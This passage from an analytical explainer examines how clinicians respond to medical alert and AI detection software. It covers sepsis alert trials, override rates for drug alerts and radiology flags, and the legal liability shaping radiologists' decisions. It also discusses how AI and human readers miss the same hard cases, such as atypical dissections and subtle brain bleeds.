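These figures count each patient once, but the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and the same patient's score can exceed the threshold repeatedly. Only one in 21 to 35 high scores is followed by sepsis within 12 hours. A nurse who receives an alert for every high score therefore finds the system far less reliable than the 13–26% figures suggest.

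### Response rates and patient outcomes

Responding to an alert doesn't always help the patient, for instance when clinicians have already started treatment. The strongest evidence that sepsis alerts help patients comes from the SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia, which randomised the order in which hospital wards began showing alerts to staff. Before a ward's turn, the software generated alerts but hid them from staff, as Critical Care Reviews explains. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports the results for the trial's 60,055 patients.

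The table lists these alongside three other deployments. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised project that also notified a pharmacist, and *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* describes a system that alerted nurses.

| Alert | What clinicians did | What happened to patients | Randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCREEN, hospital wards | Ordered more lactate tests and fluids | 90-day in-hospital mortality 15% lower | Yes, by ward |
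| Emergency flag with pharmacist notification | Gave antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0 | 24.1 days alive and out of hospital within 28 days, instead of 22.5 | Yes |
| Nurse-facing alert, emergency department | Followed the sepsis treatment bundle 5 percentage points more often | In-hospital sepsis mortality 1.9 percentage points lower | No |
| TREWS, five hospitals | Evaluated 89% of alerts | Mortality 18.7% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours | No |

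The TREWS result is the hardest to interpret because it compares patients whose alerts received different responses. Clinicians dismissed alerts more often for severely ill patients, who were more likely to die however clinicians responded. Unless the analysis fully adjusted for this, prompt confirmation would look more effective than it was.

A similar problem affects *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a non-randomised trial on general wards. Patients did worse when staff acted on fewer alerts or took longer to respond. That could be because acting on the alerts helped patients, or because short-staffed wards both respond slowly and have worse outcomes for other reasons.

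In a randomised trial in Thailand, also described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a sepsis alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time to treatment fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. For devices that monitor ward patients continuously and warn of deterioration, *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems* found better survival in five of 12 studies and no significant change in the other seven.

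These results show that alerts can save lives even when most of them are false, but not that a higher response rate would save more lives. A trial could test this only by changing the response rate while keeping the alerts the same, for example by assigning extra staff to answer alerts on some wards.

### Do clinicians respond better to fewer alerts?

Hospitals often try to reduce alarm fatigue by removing alerts, and the usual measure of success is a lower override rate. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital that retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, after which pharmacists overrode 86% instead of 93%. Removing alerts that pharmacists would have overridden anyway could produce this drop without changing how they respond to the rest. If they override 93 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 of those 93, they then override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%.

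Other evidence on alert volume is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a systematic review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the percentage clinicians overrode. They also describe a randomised trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text, in which each additional message per week reduced the odds of remembering the content by 41%. This supports the claim that volume is harmful, but the trial measured whether recipients remembered the messages, not whether they acted on them.

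Removing alerts can also mean missing patients. The share of sick patients whom a system helps clinicians identify is

share identified = sensitivity × share of true alerts that clinicians act on

TREWS had a sensitivity of 82%, and clinicians confirmed about 67% of all its true alerts, counting those they never evaluated as unconfirmed. They therefore confirmed sepsis in about 55% of the patients who had it. If the hospitals had suppressed alerts for a random half of the flagged patients, sensitivity would have fallen to 41%. Clinicians would then have had to confirm 134% of the true alerts to identify as many patients, which is impossible. If clinicians had originally acted on only 13% of true alerts, the same cut would have required them to act on 26%, which is conceivable. Reducing alerts is therefore most likely to help where clinicians ignore nearly all of them.

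Suppressing repeat alerts for the same patient is safer than suppressing alerts for different patients. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silenced further Epic alerts for eight hours after each one. The rule greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the rest were still false. If clinicians ignore the model mainly because of rational discounting, they would ignore the remaining alerts about as often as before.

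Repeating an alert is sometimes useful. In Ancker and colleagues' data, clinicians accepted about 12% of the repeats of reminders they had first overridden, perhaps because the first one came at a bad moment. If all those repeats had been silenced, some patients would have missed vaccines and tests. For drug alerts the figure was 0.1%, so silencing repeats would have removed almost none that clinicians acted on, though it might have removed a few they should have heeded.

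Waiting for stronger evidence is another way to reduce false alerts. After feedback from clinicians, the TREWS developers made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before it raised an alert. This may have made the alerts more credible, but the wait uses up some of the time that an early warning was meant to save.

A hospital that uses a more accurate model can have fewer alerts without missing more patients. The second Epic model had roughly twice the PPV of the first at the same sensitivity, so it would flag about half as many patients to find the same number of sepsis cases. All three explanations predict that clinicians would respond better after such a change, but Wong and colleagues did not measure whether they responded more often. They report that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

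## Overriding an alert, and when it is right

An override is a clinician's decision against the software's output. A radiologist can reject a flag or diagnose the finding in a scan that the software did not flag. Either decision may be right or wrong.

| Override | The patient has the finding | The patient does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a flag | She misses a finding that the software caught | She stops a false alarm |
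| Diagnosing the finding in an unflagged scan | She catches a finding that the software missed | She gives the patient a wrong diagnosis that the software did not suggest |

Human review makes the software's errors harmless only if radiologists override it whenever it is wrong. If they also override it when it is right, they undo some of its benefit.

A reasonable override can still turn out wrong. Suppose a radiologist picks the more likely diagnosis. Only about 19% of the dissection detector's flags are correct, so she should reject a flag unless the images favour a dissection by more than about four to one. In Mansuri and colleagues' study, 92% of the lung-clot detector's flags were correct, so she should accept one unless the images favour the absence of a clot by more than twelve to one. The same degree of doubt can therefore justify rejecting one flag and accepting another. In practice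 she should report a dissection even when the evidence for it is weaker than four to one, because missing one is much worse than raising a false alarm.

Clinicians also have information that the software lacks, such as the patient's history. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, this kind of information improved radiologists' performance on average. It gives a radiologist a better reason to override the software than a second look at the same image does.

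### What an override rate can show

A high override rate does not prove that the alerts are useless or that clinicians are careless. In the dissection example, the detector raises 136 flags in 10,000 scans, and 26 of those flags are correct. A radiologist who judged every flag perfectly would still override the other 110, or 81%.

The table compares her with three other readers. The cautious reader treats a missed dissection as 100 times as bad as a false report of one, so she misses almost no flagged dissections but reports a dissection in 24% of the flagged scans without one.

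| Reader | False flags rejected (of 110) | Correct flags rejected (of 26) | Override rate | Overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 110 | 0 | 81% | 100% |
| Cautious | 84 | 0 | 62% | Nearly 100% |
| Rejects 81% of flags at random | 89 | 21 | 81% | 81% |
| Rejects every flag unread | 110 | 26 | 100% | 81% |

A reader who overrides at random can have the same override rate as a perfect reader, but misses 21 dissections. The share of overrides that were right is also a limited measure, because a reader who rejects every flag without opening the scan still scores 81%. To measure judgement, a hospital has to compare the share of correct flags that a radiologist rejects with the share of false flags that she rejects. It therefore has to check whether the flags she accepted were correct, as well as the ones she rejected.

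Alerts can be useful despite a high override rate. The detector moves 26 dissections up the queue even if the radiologist rejects four flags in five.

In Knowable Magazine, Kottler suggests a simple check on individual radiologists. If a radiologist accepts 99 of 100 results from software that is 95% accurate, the department should talk to her. She has probably deferred too much, because she must have accepted about four of the five errors. But the check cannot confirm good judgement, because a radiologist who accepted 95 results could have accepted all five errors and rejected five correct results.

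### Overrides of drug alerts

Researchers have studied whether overrides are appropriate most directly for drug alerts in patient records, by checking the charts afterwards. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 such studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Reviewers in those studies, mostly pharmacists and physicians, compared the reasons for the overrides with guidelines and patients' records, and judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

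A study of outpatients by Nanji and colleagues, which the review includes, shows how little the override rate reveals.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Interaction between drugs | 60% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |

Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they wrongly overrode about six of every 100 allergy alerts and about 69 of every 100 kidney alerts. The problem seems to be the software for allergy alerts and the clinicians' response for kidney alerts.

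Whether an override is judged appropriate depends heavily on the reviewers' criteria. In one intensive care study, clinicians overrode about 87% of alerts about drug interactions, and reviewers judged none of those overrides appropriate. In another, clinicians overrode 92%, and reviewers judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. A gap that large suggests that the alerts or the criteria differed, not just the clinicians. Reviewers in the same study usually agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.97 (1 is perfect agreement). This shows that they applied their criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be wrong.

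The word "override" can also be misleading. According to Poly and colleagues, the most common reasons clinicians gave for overriding alerts were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. A doctor who prescribes the drug and monitors the patient as the alert recommends has followed its advice, but her response is still recorded as an override. Some overrides do cause harm. Five of the 23 studies in their review examined harmful drug effects, and the review lists an increase after inappropriate overrides in all five.

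An override can be appropriate even if the clinician used no judgement. In one hospital, clinicians overrode 96% of alerts, and a pharmacist judged 84.5% of the overrides appropriate. Clinicians who dismissed nearly every alert unread would produce the same figures if about 85% of the alerts were irrelevant. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit. Habitual overrides are appropriate only when the alert happens to be wrong.

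*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 182 accepted alerts as well as 200 overridden ones, and found that only 28 of the 382 were clinically relevant. At least 154 of the accepted alerts were therefore irrelevant, so doctors accepted many alerts that they could safely have dismissed. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the 7% relevance rate does not describe drug alerts in general.

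Some evidence suggests that clinicians read alerts before overriding them. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them break down certain painkillers slowly. Clinicians overrode 30% of the alerts for patients with the most severe form of this trait and 39% for those with a milder form. The overall rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, whereas growing alarm fatigue would have raised it.

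The patient's history mattered much more in that study. Clinicians overrode 60% of alerts if the patient had taken such a painkiller before, and only about 4% if not. They may have reasoned that the patient tolerated the drug, or dismissed the alert without reading it because the prescription was a repeat.

### Five years with a lung-clot detector

For image analysis, the study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offers an unusually long record of overrides. A large academic health system installed the clot detector at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. The researchers tracked 117,063 scans from 2012 to 2024, signed by 389 radiologists, and had the software's output for 53,880 of them. The paper's percentages give roughly these counts:

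| | Radiologist reported a clot | Radiologist reported no clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,806 | 938 | 5,744 |
| Unflagged | 846 | 47,290 | 48,136 |

The 84% agreement with flags and 97% agreement with all-clears are averages that count every radiologist equally, regardless of how many scans each read. A gap would appear even if radiologists were always right, because a larger share of all-clears is correct. A perfect reader using the detector in Mansuri and colleagues' study would agree with 92% of flags and 98% of all-clears. The gap therefore does not by itself establish the researchers' conclusion that radiologists accept all-clears more readily than flags. Radiologists overrode about as many flags as all-clears.

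Radiologists rejected about 30% of flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. Throughout the period, they diagnosed clots in 2–3% of unflagged scans.

Radiologists differed widely in how often they rejected flags. In the fifth year, the typical radiologist rejected none, while the 5% who rejected most rejected about half or more. Some of this spread must be chance, because most radiologists saw few flags. The median radiologist read 5.4 lung-clot scans a month, which implies about seven flags a year. If every radiologist had the same 12% chance of rejecting each flag, about 41% of those with seven flags would reject none, and a radiologist with only two flags would have a 23% chance of rejecting at least half of them.

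The software also recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the image preview that came with a flag. The researchers divided 153 radiologists into four groups by this measure.

| Average share of flags with the preview viewed | Agreement with flags |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group bypassed the flags and relied on their own reading, while the last group checked them and found reasons to reject some. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a radiologist who sees nothing wrong in a flagged scan has more reason to open the preview and see what the software marked. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after she had opened the scan, so she could often have begun to form an opinion before seeing one.

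Women rejected 12% of flags and men 18% (p = 0.037), but after so many comparisons this difference could easily be chance. Neither experience nor time of day made a clear difference.

Radiologists diagnosed clots in about 10% of scans before and after the software was introduced. Thirty-day mortality rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, which the researchers describe as roughly unchanged. The rise is more than five times its standard error, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it. But the share of scans from the emergency department also grew from 56% to 75%, and the later period included the Covid-19 pandemic, so this comparison cannot show whether the software helped or harmed patients.

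### Learning or automation bias?

Radiologists may have rejected fewer flags because they learned that the software was usually right, or because they stopped checking its flags carefully. Which explanation is more likely depends on how many flags were false.

Suppose a radiologist who used to reject 30 of every 100 flags now rejects only 12. Her judgement could have improved or worsened, depending on how many flags are false. If 12 of every 100 are false, she used to reject at least 18 correct ones and may have learned to reject exactly the false ones. If 30 are false, her original rejections may all have been right, and she now accepts at least 18 false flags.

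The study's data cannot distinguish these cases because the radiologist's report is the only record of the diagnosis. If a radiologist reports a clot only because the software flagged one, the flag counts as correct. The 92% PPV from Mansuri and colleagues has the same weakness, so it cannot answer the question either.

Other changes could have lowered the rejection rate. The manufacturer improved the interface during the study. If clots became more common among the patients scanned, a larger share of flags would have been correct. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may have encouraged radiologists to agree with the software, to reduce missed diagnoses and potential liability.

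Follow-up scans may show whether the radiologist or the software was right. Of 35,896 patients scanned with the software in use, 1,375 had another scan for lung clots within 30 days. The table shows what happened when the two had disagreed on the first scan.

| First scan | Second scan: neither found a clot | Both found a clot | Only the radiologist found one | Only the software found one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
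| Only the radiologist found a clot | 54% | 15% | 31% | 0% |
| Only the software found a clot | 65% | 31% | 4% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with groups of only about 48 and 26 patients. Even with larger groups, the second scan would not show whether the radiologist had read the first one correctly. Patients whose radiologist diagnosed a clot normally receive blood thinners, so a real clot may have dissolved before the second scan. If the radiologist rejected a flag, the patient probably went untreated, and a clot on the second scan could be either one the radiologist missed or a new one.

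The patients who returned were also a small and unusual group, presumably scanned again because their symptoms persisted or the first result left their doctors unsure. Their second scans went through the same software and were read by radiologists from the same hospitals. If the radiologists again found a clot and the software again flagged none, the radiologists may have been right both times or may have twice mistaken the same harmless feature for a clot.

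### Nobody checks an agreement

Having other experts review the original images is more informative. Respiratory Therapy reports on a study of more than 32,000 lung-clot scans in which the software and the radiologists agreed 97.8% of the time. According to DOTmed, adjudicators sided with the radiologists in 85.6% of the cases where they had rejected a flag, and in 89.8% of those where they had found a clot that the software missed. Most overrides of both kinds were right, but about one rejected flag in seven was probably a real clot.

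DOTmed also quotes a sensitivity of 99.2% for radiologists working with the software. If the adjudicators reviewed only disagreements, that figure leaves out every clot that both the radiologist and the software missed.

When the radiologist and the software both find nothing, nobody has a reason to look again. This is known as the verification problem. In Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' data, both found nothing in 47,290 scans, or 88% of those with software output. Any clot that both missed is among these scans, so the argument that human review makes software errors harmless is hardest to test in the cases that matter most.

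Hospitals tend to use the radiologist's report as a proxy for the correct diagnosis when they check detection software. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) explain that reviewing cases by hand takes too much time and expertise, and that radiologists often resist requests to verify the software's results as they work. They used nine language models to identify which reports on 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals described a brain bleed. The hospitals could then compare those classifications with a bleed detector's output.

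Two radiologists read 1,726 of the reports, mostly from cases where the detector's and the language models' results differed, and found 14% too ambiguous or incomplete to classify. The language models also often misclassified scalp swelling as bleeding inside the skull.

Even a perfect reading of the reports would not reveal a bleed that both the radiologist and the detector missed. The radiologists had also seen the detector's output, so a wrong flag could change the report used to check it. Flanders and colleagues call this incorporation bias.

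A hospital can partly address the problem by having experts re-read a random sample of the scans on which everyone agreed, without seeing the software's output or the original report. If they re-read 3,000 of the 47,290 scans and found no clot, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 contained one, which would still allow for up to 47 missed clots.

Having experts re-read unflagged scans to look for missed cases becomes impractical for rarer findings. If radiologists find 90% of the dissections that the detector misses, only about one unflagged scan in 22,500 contains a dissection that both missed, so experts would have to re-read tens of thousands of scans to find even one.

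Sampling only the flagged scans takes less work, but it can show only how often flags are wrong, not how many bleeds the detector missed. Flanders and colleagues describe a project that reviewed the images and reports for 200 of 13,569 scans flagged by a bleed detector.

*A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* describes a check of the software by auditing radiologists at a British company that reads scans remotely. They found 16 missed bleeds and 69 false flags. They judged none of the missed bleeds significant. Most of the false flags had recognisable causes, including patient movement (21), tumours that look like fresh blood (15) and calcified structures (14). A radiologist who sees one of these where the software suspects a bleed has a good reason to reject the flag.

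A hospital could also hide the software's output on a random share of scans until the radiologist had signed her report. Her diagnosis would then be independent of the software, and the hospital could see what she missed without it. Larson and colleagues similarly avoided incorporation bias by testing their 13 detectors before the practice put them into use. However, hiding the output does not reveal findings that both she and the software missed, and it withholds the software's help from some patients.

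Statistics can give a rough estimate of those double misses. If the radiologist and the software make independent errors, then

clots missed by both = (found only by the software × found only by the radiologist) ÷ found by both

If the adjudicators' percentages also applied to Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' scans, about 135 of the 938 rejected flags would be real clots, and so would about 760 of the 846 clots diagnosed in unflagged scans. Radiologists and the software agreed on 4,806 clots, so the formula gives about 21 that both missed. The true number is probably higher because both tend to miss small clots.

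Patients' later health can reveal some errors that no one noticed at the time. Breast screening is well suited to this because researchers can count the cancers that appear between screening rounds, as the MASAI trial did, and these reveal some of what everyone missed. It is harder with a dissection, because the patient may die before anyone repeats the scan, and without an autopsy the cause may stay unknown.

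### How jurors judge a rejected flag

Radiologists report little trust in software that contradicts them. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used a brain-bleed detector. Half trusted it when it agreed with their interpretation, but only two trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. If radiologists never change their minds because of a detector, it cannot correct their diagnoses, though it may still speed up their work.

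The threat of a lawsuit has the opposite effect. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes a 2025 experiment in which 1,334 mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient or the patient's family.

| What jurors read about the software | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
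|---|---|---|
| No software in use | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the finding | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also missed the finding, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It flagged the finding | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It flagged the finding, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors judged the radiologist more harshly if she had rejected a correct AI flag than if she had missed the same brain bleed without AI. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". Telling jurors the AI's error rate removed the extra blame in the brain-bleed case. A radiologist who rejected a dissection flag could truthfully tell a jury that about four in five such flags are false, though nobody has tested how jurors would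 respond to that.

Bernstein's group then tested whether the way the radiologist worked made a difference, in an experiment published in March 2026 and described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The 282 participants read about a patient with stroke symptoms who needed a brain scan before receiving a drug that can worsen bleeding. The software correctly flagged a bleed, but the radiologist reported none, and the drug caused irreversible brain damage.

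*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the patient when they read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan once, after seeing the flag. Among those who read that she had also interpreted it before seeing the flag, 74 of 140 (53%) did. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the lower figure is close to the earlier result for a radiologist working without software.

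The researchers did not ask jurors for their reasons. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process and see a single reading as passive deference to the machine. Deference is an odd explanation, since the radiologist in the story had rejected the machine's advice. Jurors may simply have thought that two readings showed more care, even though the radiologist reached the same wrong answer both times.

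Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that practices have to weigh the radiologist's lower legal risk against the extra time a second reading takes. The experiment did not measure whether the second reading would help her find more bleeds.

These results give radiologists a reason to accept flags they believe are false. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's account that "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high", and that patients then go through the anxiety and discomfort of further tests. The two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm study felt the same pressure to follow up doubtful marks.

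The threshold rule gives a rough idea of how much legal liability distorts a radiologist's decision. In the brain-bleed case, rejecting a correct flag multiplied the share of jurors who sided with the patient by about 1.3. If that made a miss 130 times as bad for the radiologist as a false alarm, instead of 100 times, the probability above which she reports a bleed would fall only slightly, from 1% to about 0.8%. A bigger distortion is that a needless follow-up scan has very little effect on her, because the patient has the worry and someone else usually pays.

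The jurors' responses give radiologists no extra reason to be careful with unflagged scans. Jurors did not blame the radiologist significantly more or less when the software had also missed the finding, and fewer sided with the patient once they knew that the software's all-clears were nearly always right. A radiologist who worried only about lawsuits would therefore examine flagged scans most closely, although she is the only safeguard for a patient whose finding the software missed.

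Real juries might reach different verdicts, because jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, while these participants each read a short story online. Every story was about a missed finding, so the results do not show how jurors would treat a radiologist who harmed a patient by accepting a false flag. According to AJMC, it is also unknown whether reading the scan twice would protect a radiologist if the software had missed the finding too.

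## When the system's errors cluster in certain patients

A detector's sensitivity is an average over everyone who has the finding, so the detector may work badly in some groups of patients even when the average looks acceptable. The dissection detector has a sensitivity of 85.4% and misses about four dissections in every 10,000 scans. The sensitivity alone does not show whether all patients with a dissection have a similar risk of being missed or whether the risk is concentrated in a few of them.

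Suppose 24 of the 30 dissections in those scans look typical and six look atypical, perhaps because the tear is short or the dye has filled the vessel poorly. The split is invented, but it gives the published average.

| Dissections | Number | Sensitivity | Missed by the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 24 | 95% | 1.2 |
| Atypical | 6 | 47% | 3.2 |
| All | 30 | 85.4% | 4.4 |

Only a fifth of the dissections are atypical, but they account for about 73% of the misses.

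The lung-clot detector that Mansuri and colleagues studied shows a milder version of this pattern. It found 89.7% of acute clots but only 65.3% of older ones. Older clots were 12% of the total, but these percentages imply that they were about 31% of the misses. Older clots are usually less urgent, so missing one probably does less harm than missing a dissection.

### How hard cases produce shared misses

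The argument that human review makes software errors harmless depends on the radiologist's errors being independent of the software's. If their errors are independent and she misses 10% of all dissections, she will miss 10% of the 4.4 that the software missed, or 0.44.

But atypical dissections are probably harder for her too. Suppose she misses 5% of typical dissections and 30% of atypical ones, which still averages 10%. She and the software then both miss 0.06 typical dissections and 0.95 atypical ones, about 1.0 in total, which is more than twice what would be expected if their errors were independent. She misses 23% of the dissections that the software leaves unflagged, even though she reads every scan with full attention and ignores the software.

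Within each group, this calculation treats the two sets of errors as independent. The overlap comes entirely from mixing easy and hard cases. In general,

share missed by both = (software's miss rate × reader's miss rate) + covariance of the two miss rates across cases

The covariance is positive if cases hard for the software also tend to be hard for the reader. In the example, the product of the miss rates is 1.46% and the covariance is 1.92%, so the software and the reader both miss 3.38% of dissections. If the software mainly missed cases that she found easy, the covariance would be negative, and the two would miss fewer dissections together than if their errors were independent.

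Software engineers encountered this problem in the 1980s. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, describe an experiment that put 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than independence predicted. Theoretical work had already shown that this happens because some inputs are harder than others for any program. A detector that learned from scans radiologists labelled could also have picked up their blind spots, which its users may share.

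Trust in the software makes the overlap worse. About 23 of the 26 dissections that it correctly flags are typical, so a radiologist's good experience with it comes mostly from typical cases. In the earlier example, an all-clear should lower her estimate of the chance of a dissection from 40% to about 9%, based on the software's average sensitivity. The right figure is 3% if the patient's dissection would be typical, but 26% if it would be atypical. If she relies on the average, she will be too reassured about patients with atypical dissections, which the software misses most often.

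### Do people and software miss the same cases?

In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026) measured how often software and residents missed the same brain bleeds at Geneva University Hospitals. They ran Aidoc's detector on 2,153 emergency head scans and hid its output from the doctors, so automation bias cannot explain any shared misses. Senior radiologists diagnosed 331 bleeds, of which the software had missed 53 and the residents who read the scans first had missed 12. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared about two misses, but they shared six. Chance alone would produce an overlap that large less than 1% of the time.

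Residents missed 11% of the bleeds that the software missed, compared with 2% of those it caught. They still caught 47 of the software's 53 misses. The true overlap between the residents' misses and the software's may be larger, because the count leaves out any bleed that the senior radiologists also missed.

These numbers also help check the formula that estimates double misses from the cases that only one party found. For Geneva, the formula gives about one double miss, but there were six. If the earlier estimate of 21 lung clots missed by both radiologists and software is too low by the same factor, the true number is about 120. That factor is very uncertain because it is based on only six bleeds, but the formula would be expected to give too low a number if the same cases are hard for both radiologists and software.

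Evidence from breast screening also suggests that AI and radiologists make correlated errors. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* examined the 10% of Norwegian mammograms with the highest AI scores. These mammograms included 93% of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, but only 38% of the interval cancers, which were diagnosed between screening rounds.

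Some interval cancers are invisible on the earlier mammogram, so not all of them are misses. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms for 46 interval cancers and found no sign of cancer in 41%. If the same share were invisible in Norway, and the AI scored none of those highly, it would have caught 64% of the visible ones, which is still far below 93%.

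In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, the software marked the correct location of only three of 18 cancers that radiologists had missed. However, half of the 18 were found on MRI and may have been invisible on a mammogram. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) tried to predict how radiologists and AI would perform together on mammograms, but the curves that assumed no correlation did not fit the data.

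Even when radiologists and software tend to miss the same cases, their errors can differ enough that they miss fewer together than either does alone. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, the software missed seven lung clots at three centres and radiologists missed 17, but radiologists working with the software missed only two.

*An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* also found that the cancers only the AI missed had a smaller median size (9 mm) than those only the human readers missed (21 mm). But the researchers selected cancers on which the AI and the readers disagreed. This excludes every cancer that both missed, so the study cannot show how often their errors coincide.

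### Early evidence of hidden subgroups

Researchers first documented the problem in experimental models. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) pointed out that one diagnostic label can cover several groups that look different, and that good results on a large, easy group can mask poor results on a small, hard one. They called this hidden stratification. A hip-fracture model with an overall sensitivity of 98.1% found only 90.0% of subtle fractures.

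One chest X-ray model for collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.94 when the X-ray showed a chest drain and 0.77 when it did not. A drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, and 80% of the positive X-rays contained one, so the model had probably learned to recognise drains. It did worse on untreated patients, whom a triage system most needs to find.

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested models on several large sets of chest X-rays. The models more often labelled ill patients as healthy when those patients were from under-served groups, including female patients, Black patients and patients on low incomes. The problem persists in newer models. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a model's rate of wrongly reporting no abnormality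 differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

Hospitals can check for errors only in the subgroups they can identify. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns that comparing patients by recorded attributes will not reveal errors caused by features of the image signal, which no clinical log records.

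Some researchers therefore use an algorithm to search for patient groups in which the system performs poorly. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports subgroups with sensitivities from 10% to 98%, but that range exaggerates the problem. The 98% group consisted of patients for whom the model had predicted disease, so its sensitivity was bound to be high. The 10% group, men with a high body mass index, is a more useful finding, although the estimate had a margin of error of ten percentage points either way.

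### Where deployed products fail

Commercial detectors' errors seem to depend more on how the finding looks than on who the patient is. Pedrini and colleagues' results show how much sensitivity can vary with the type of bleed, for example between a subdural bleed, which lies between the brain and its outer covering, and a subarachnoid bleed, which lies closer to the brain's surface.

| Bleeds in the Geneva study | Number | Found by the software | Found by residents |
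|---|---|---|---|
| Several types at once | 130 | 97.7% | 98.5% |
| Subarachnoid only | 70 | 78.6% | 92.9% |
| Subdural only, fresh | 53 | 64.2% | 94.3% |
| Subdural only, older | 12 | 33.3% | 100% |

Both the software and the residents missed thin subdural bleeds and small subarachnoid ones. The software also missed eight of the 12 older subdural bleeds, which look darker than fresh blood on a scan, but the residents found all 12. Human review works well when the reader does not share the software's weakness.

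Detectors differ in which type of bleed they detect least reliably. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* pooled results from many studies and found that research algorithms had the lowest sensitivity, 74.9%, for epidural bleeds, which occur just inside the skull. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, sensitivity was lowest for subdural bleeds, at 88.4%.

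Bleed size is a more consistent factor. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) used a group of other models to check the output of an FDA-cleared detector. The models agreed with the detector most on large bleeds, and both the models and the detector were unreliable on very subtle ones. A second program may therefore give little protection where the first is weakest.

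Small bleeds are often less dangerous. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, 10 of the software's 11 misses were in the mildest category of a severity scale. Errors do less harm than the overall sensitivity suggests when they cluster in mild cases, and more when they cluster in untreated collapsed lungs.

Differences between demographic groups were smaller. Mansuri and colleagues' lung-clot detector had a sensitivity of 88.5% in White patients, 85.9% in Black patients and 83.6% in Hispanic patients, but the margins of error overlapped. Women and men differed by less than one percentage point. The largest gap was in outpatients aged 40 to 65, for whom sensitivity was 77.1%, but that estimate is imprecise. In Geneva, sensitivity was 78.9% in patients aged 70 or over and about 88% in younger patients, a difference that could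 be due to chance.

These comparisons would miss some kinds of inequality because they used radiologists' reports as the correct answers. If radiologists overlook more clots or bleeds in one group, the software's misses in that group will be undercounted.

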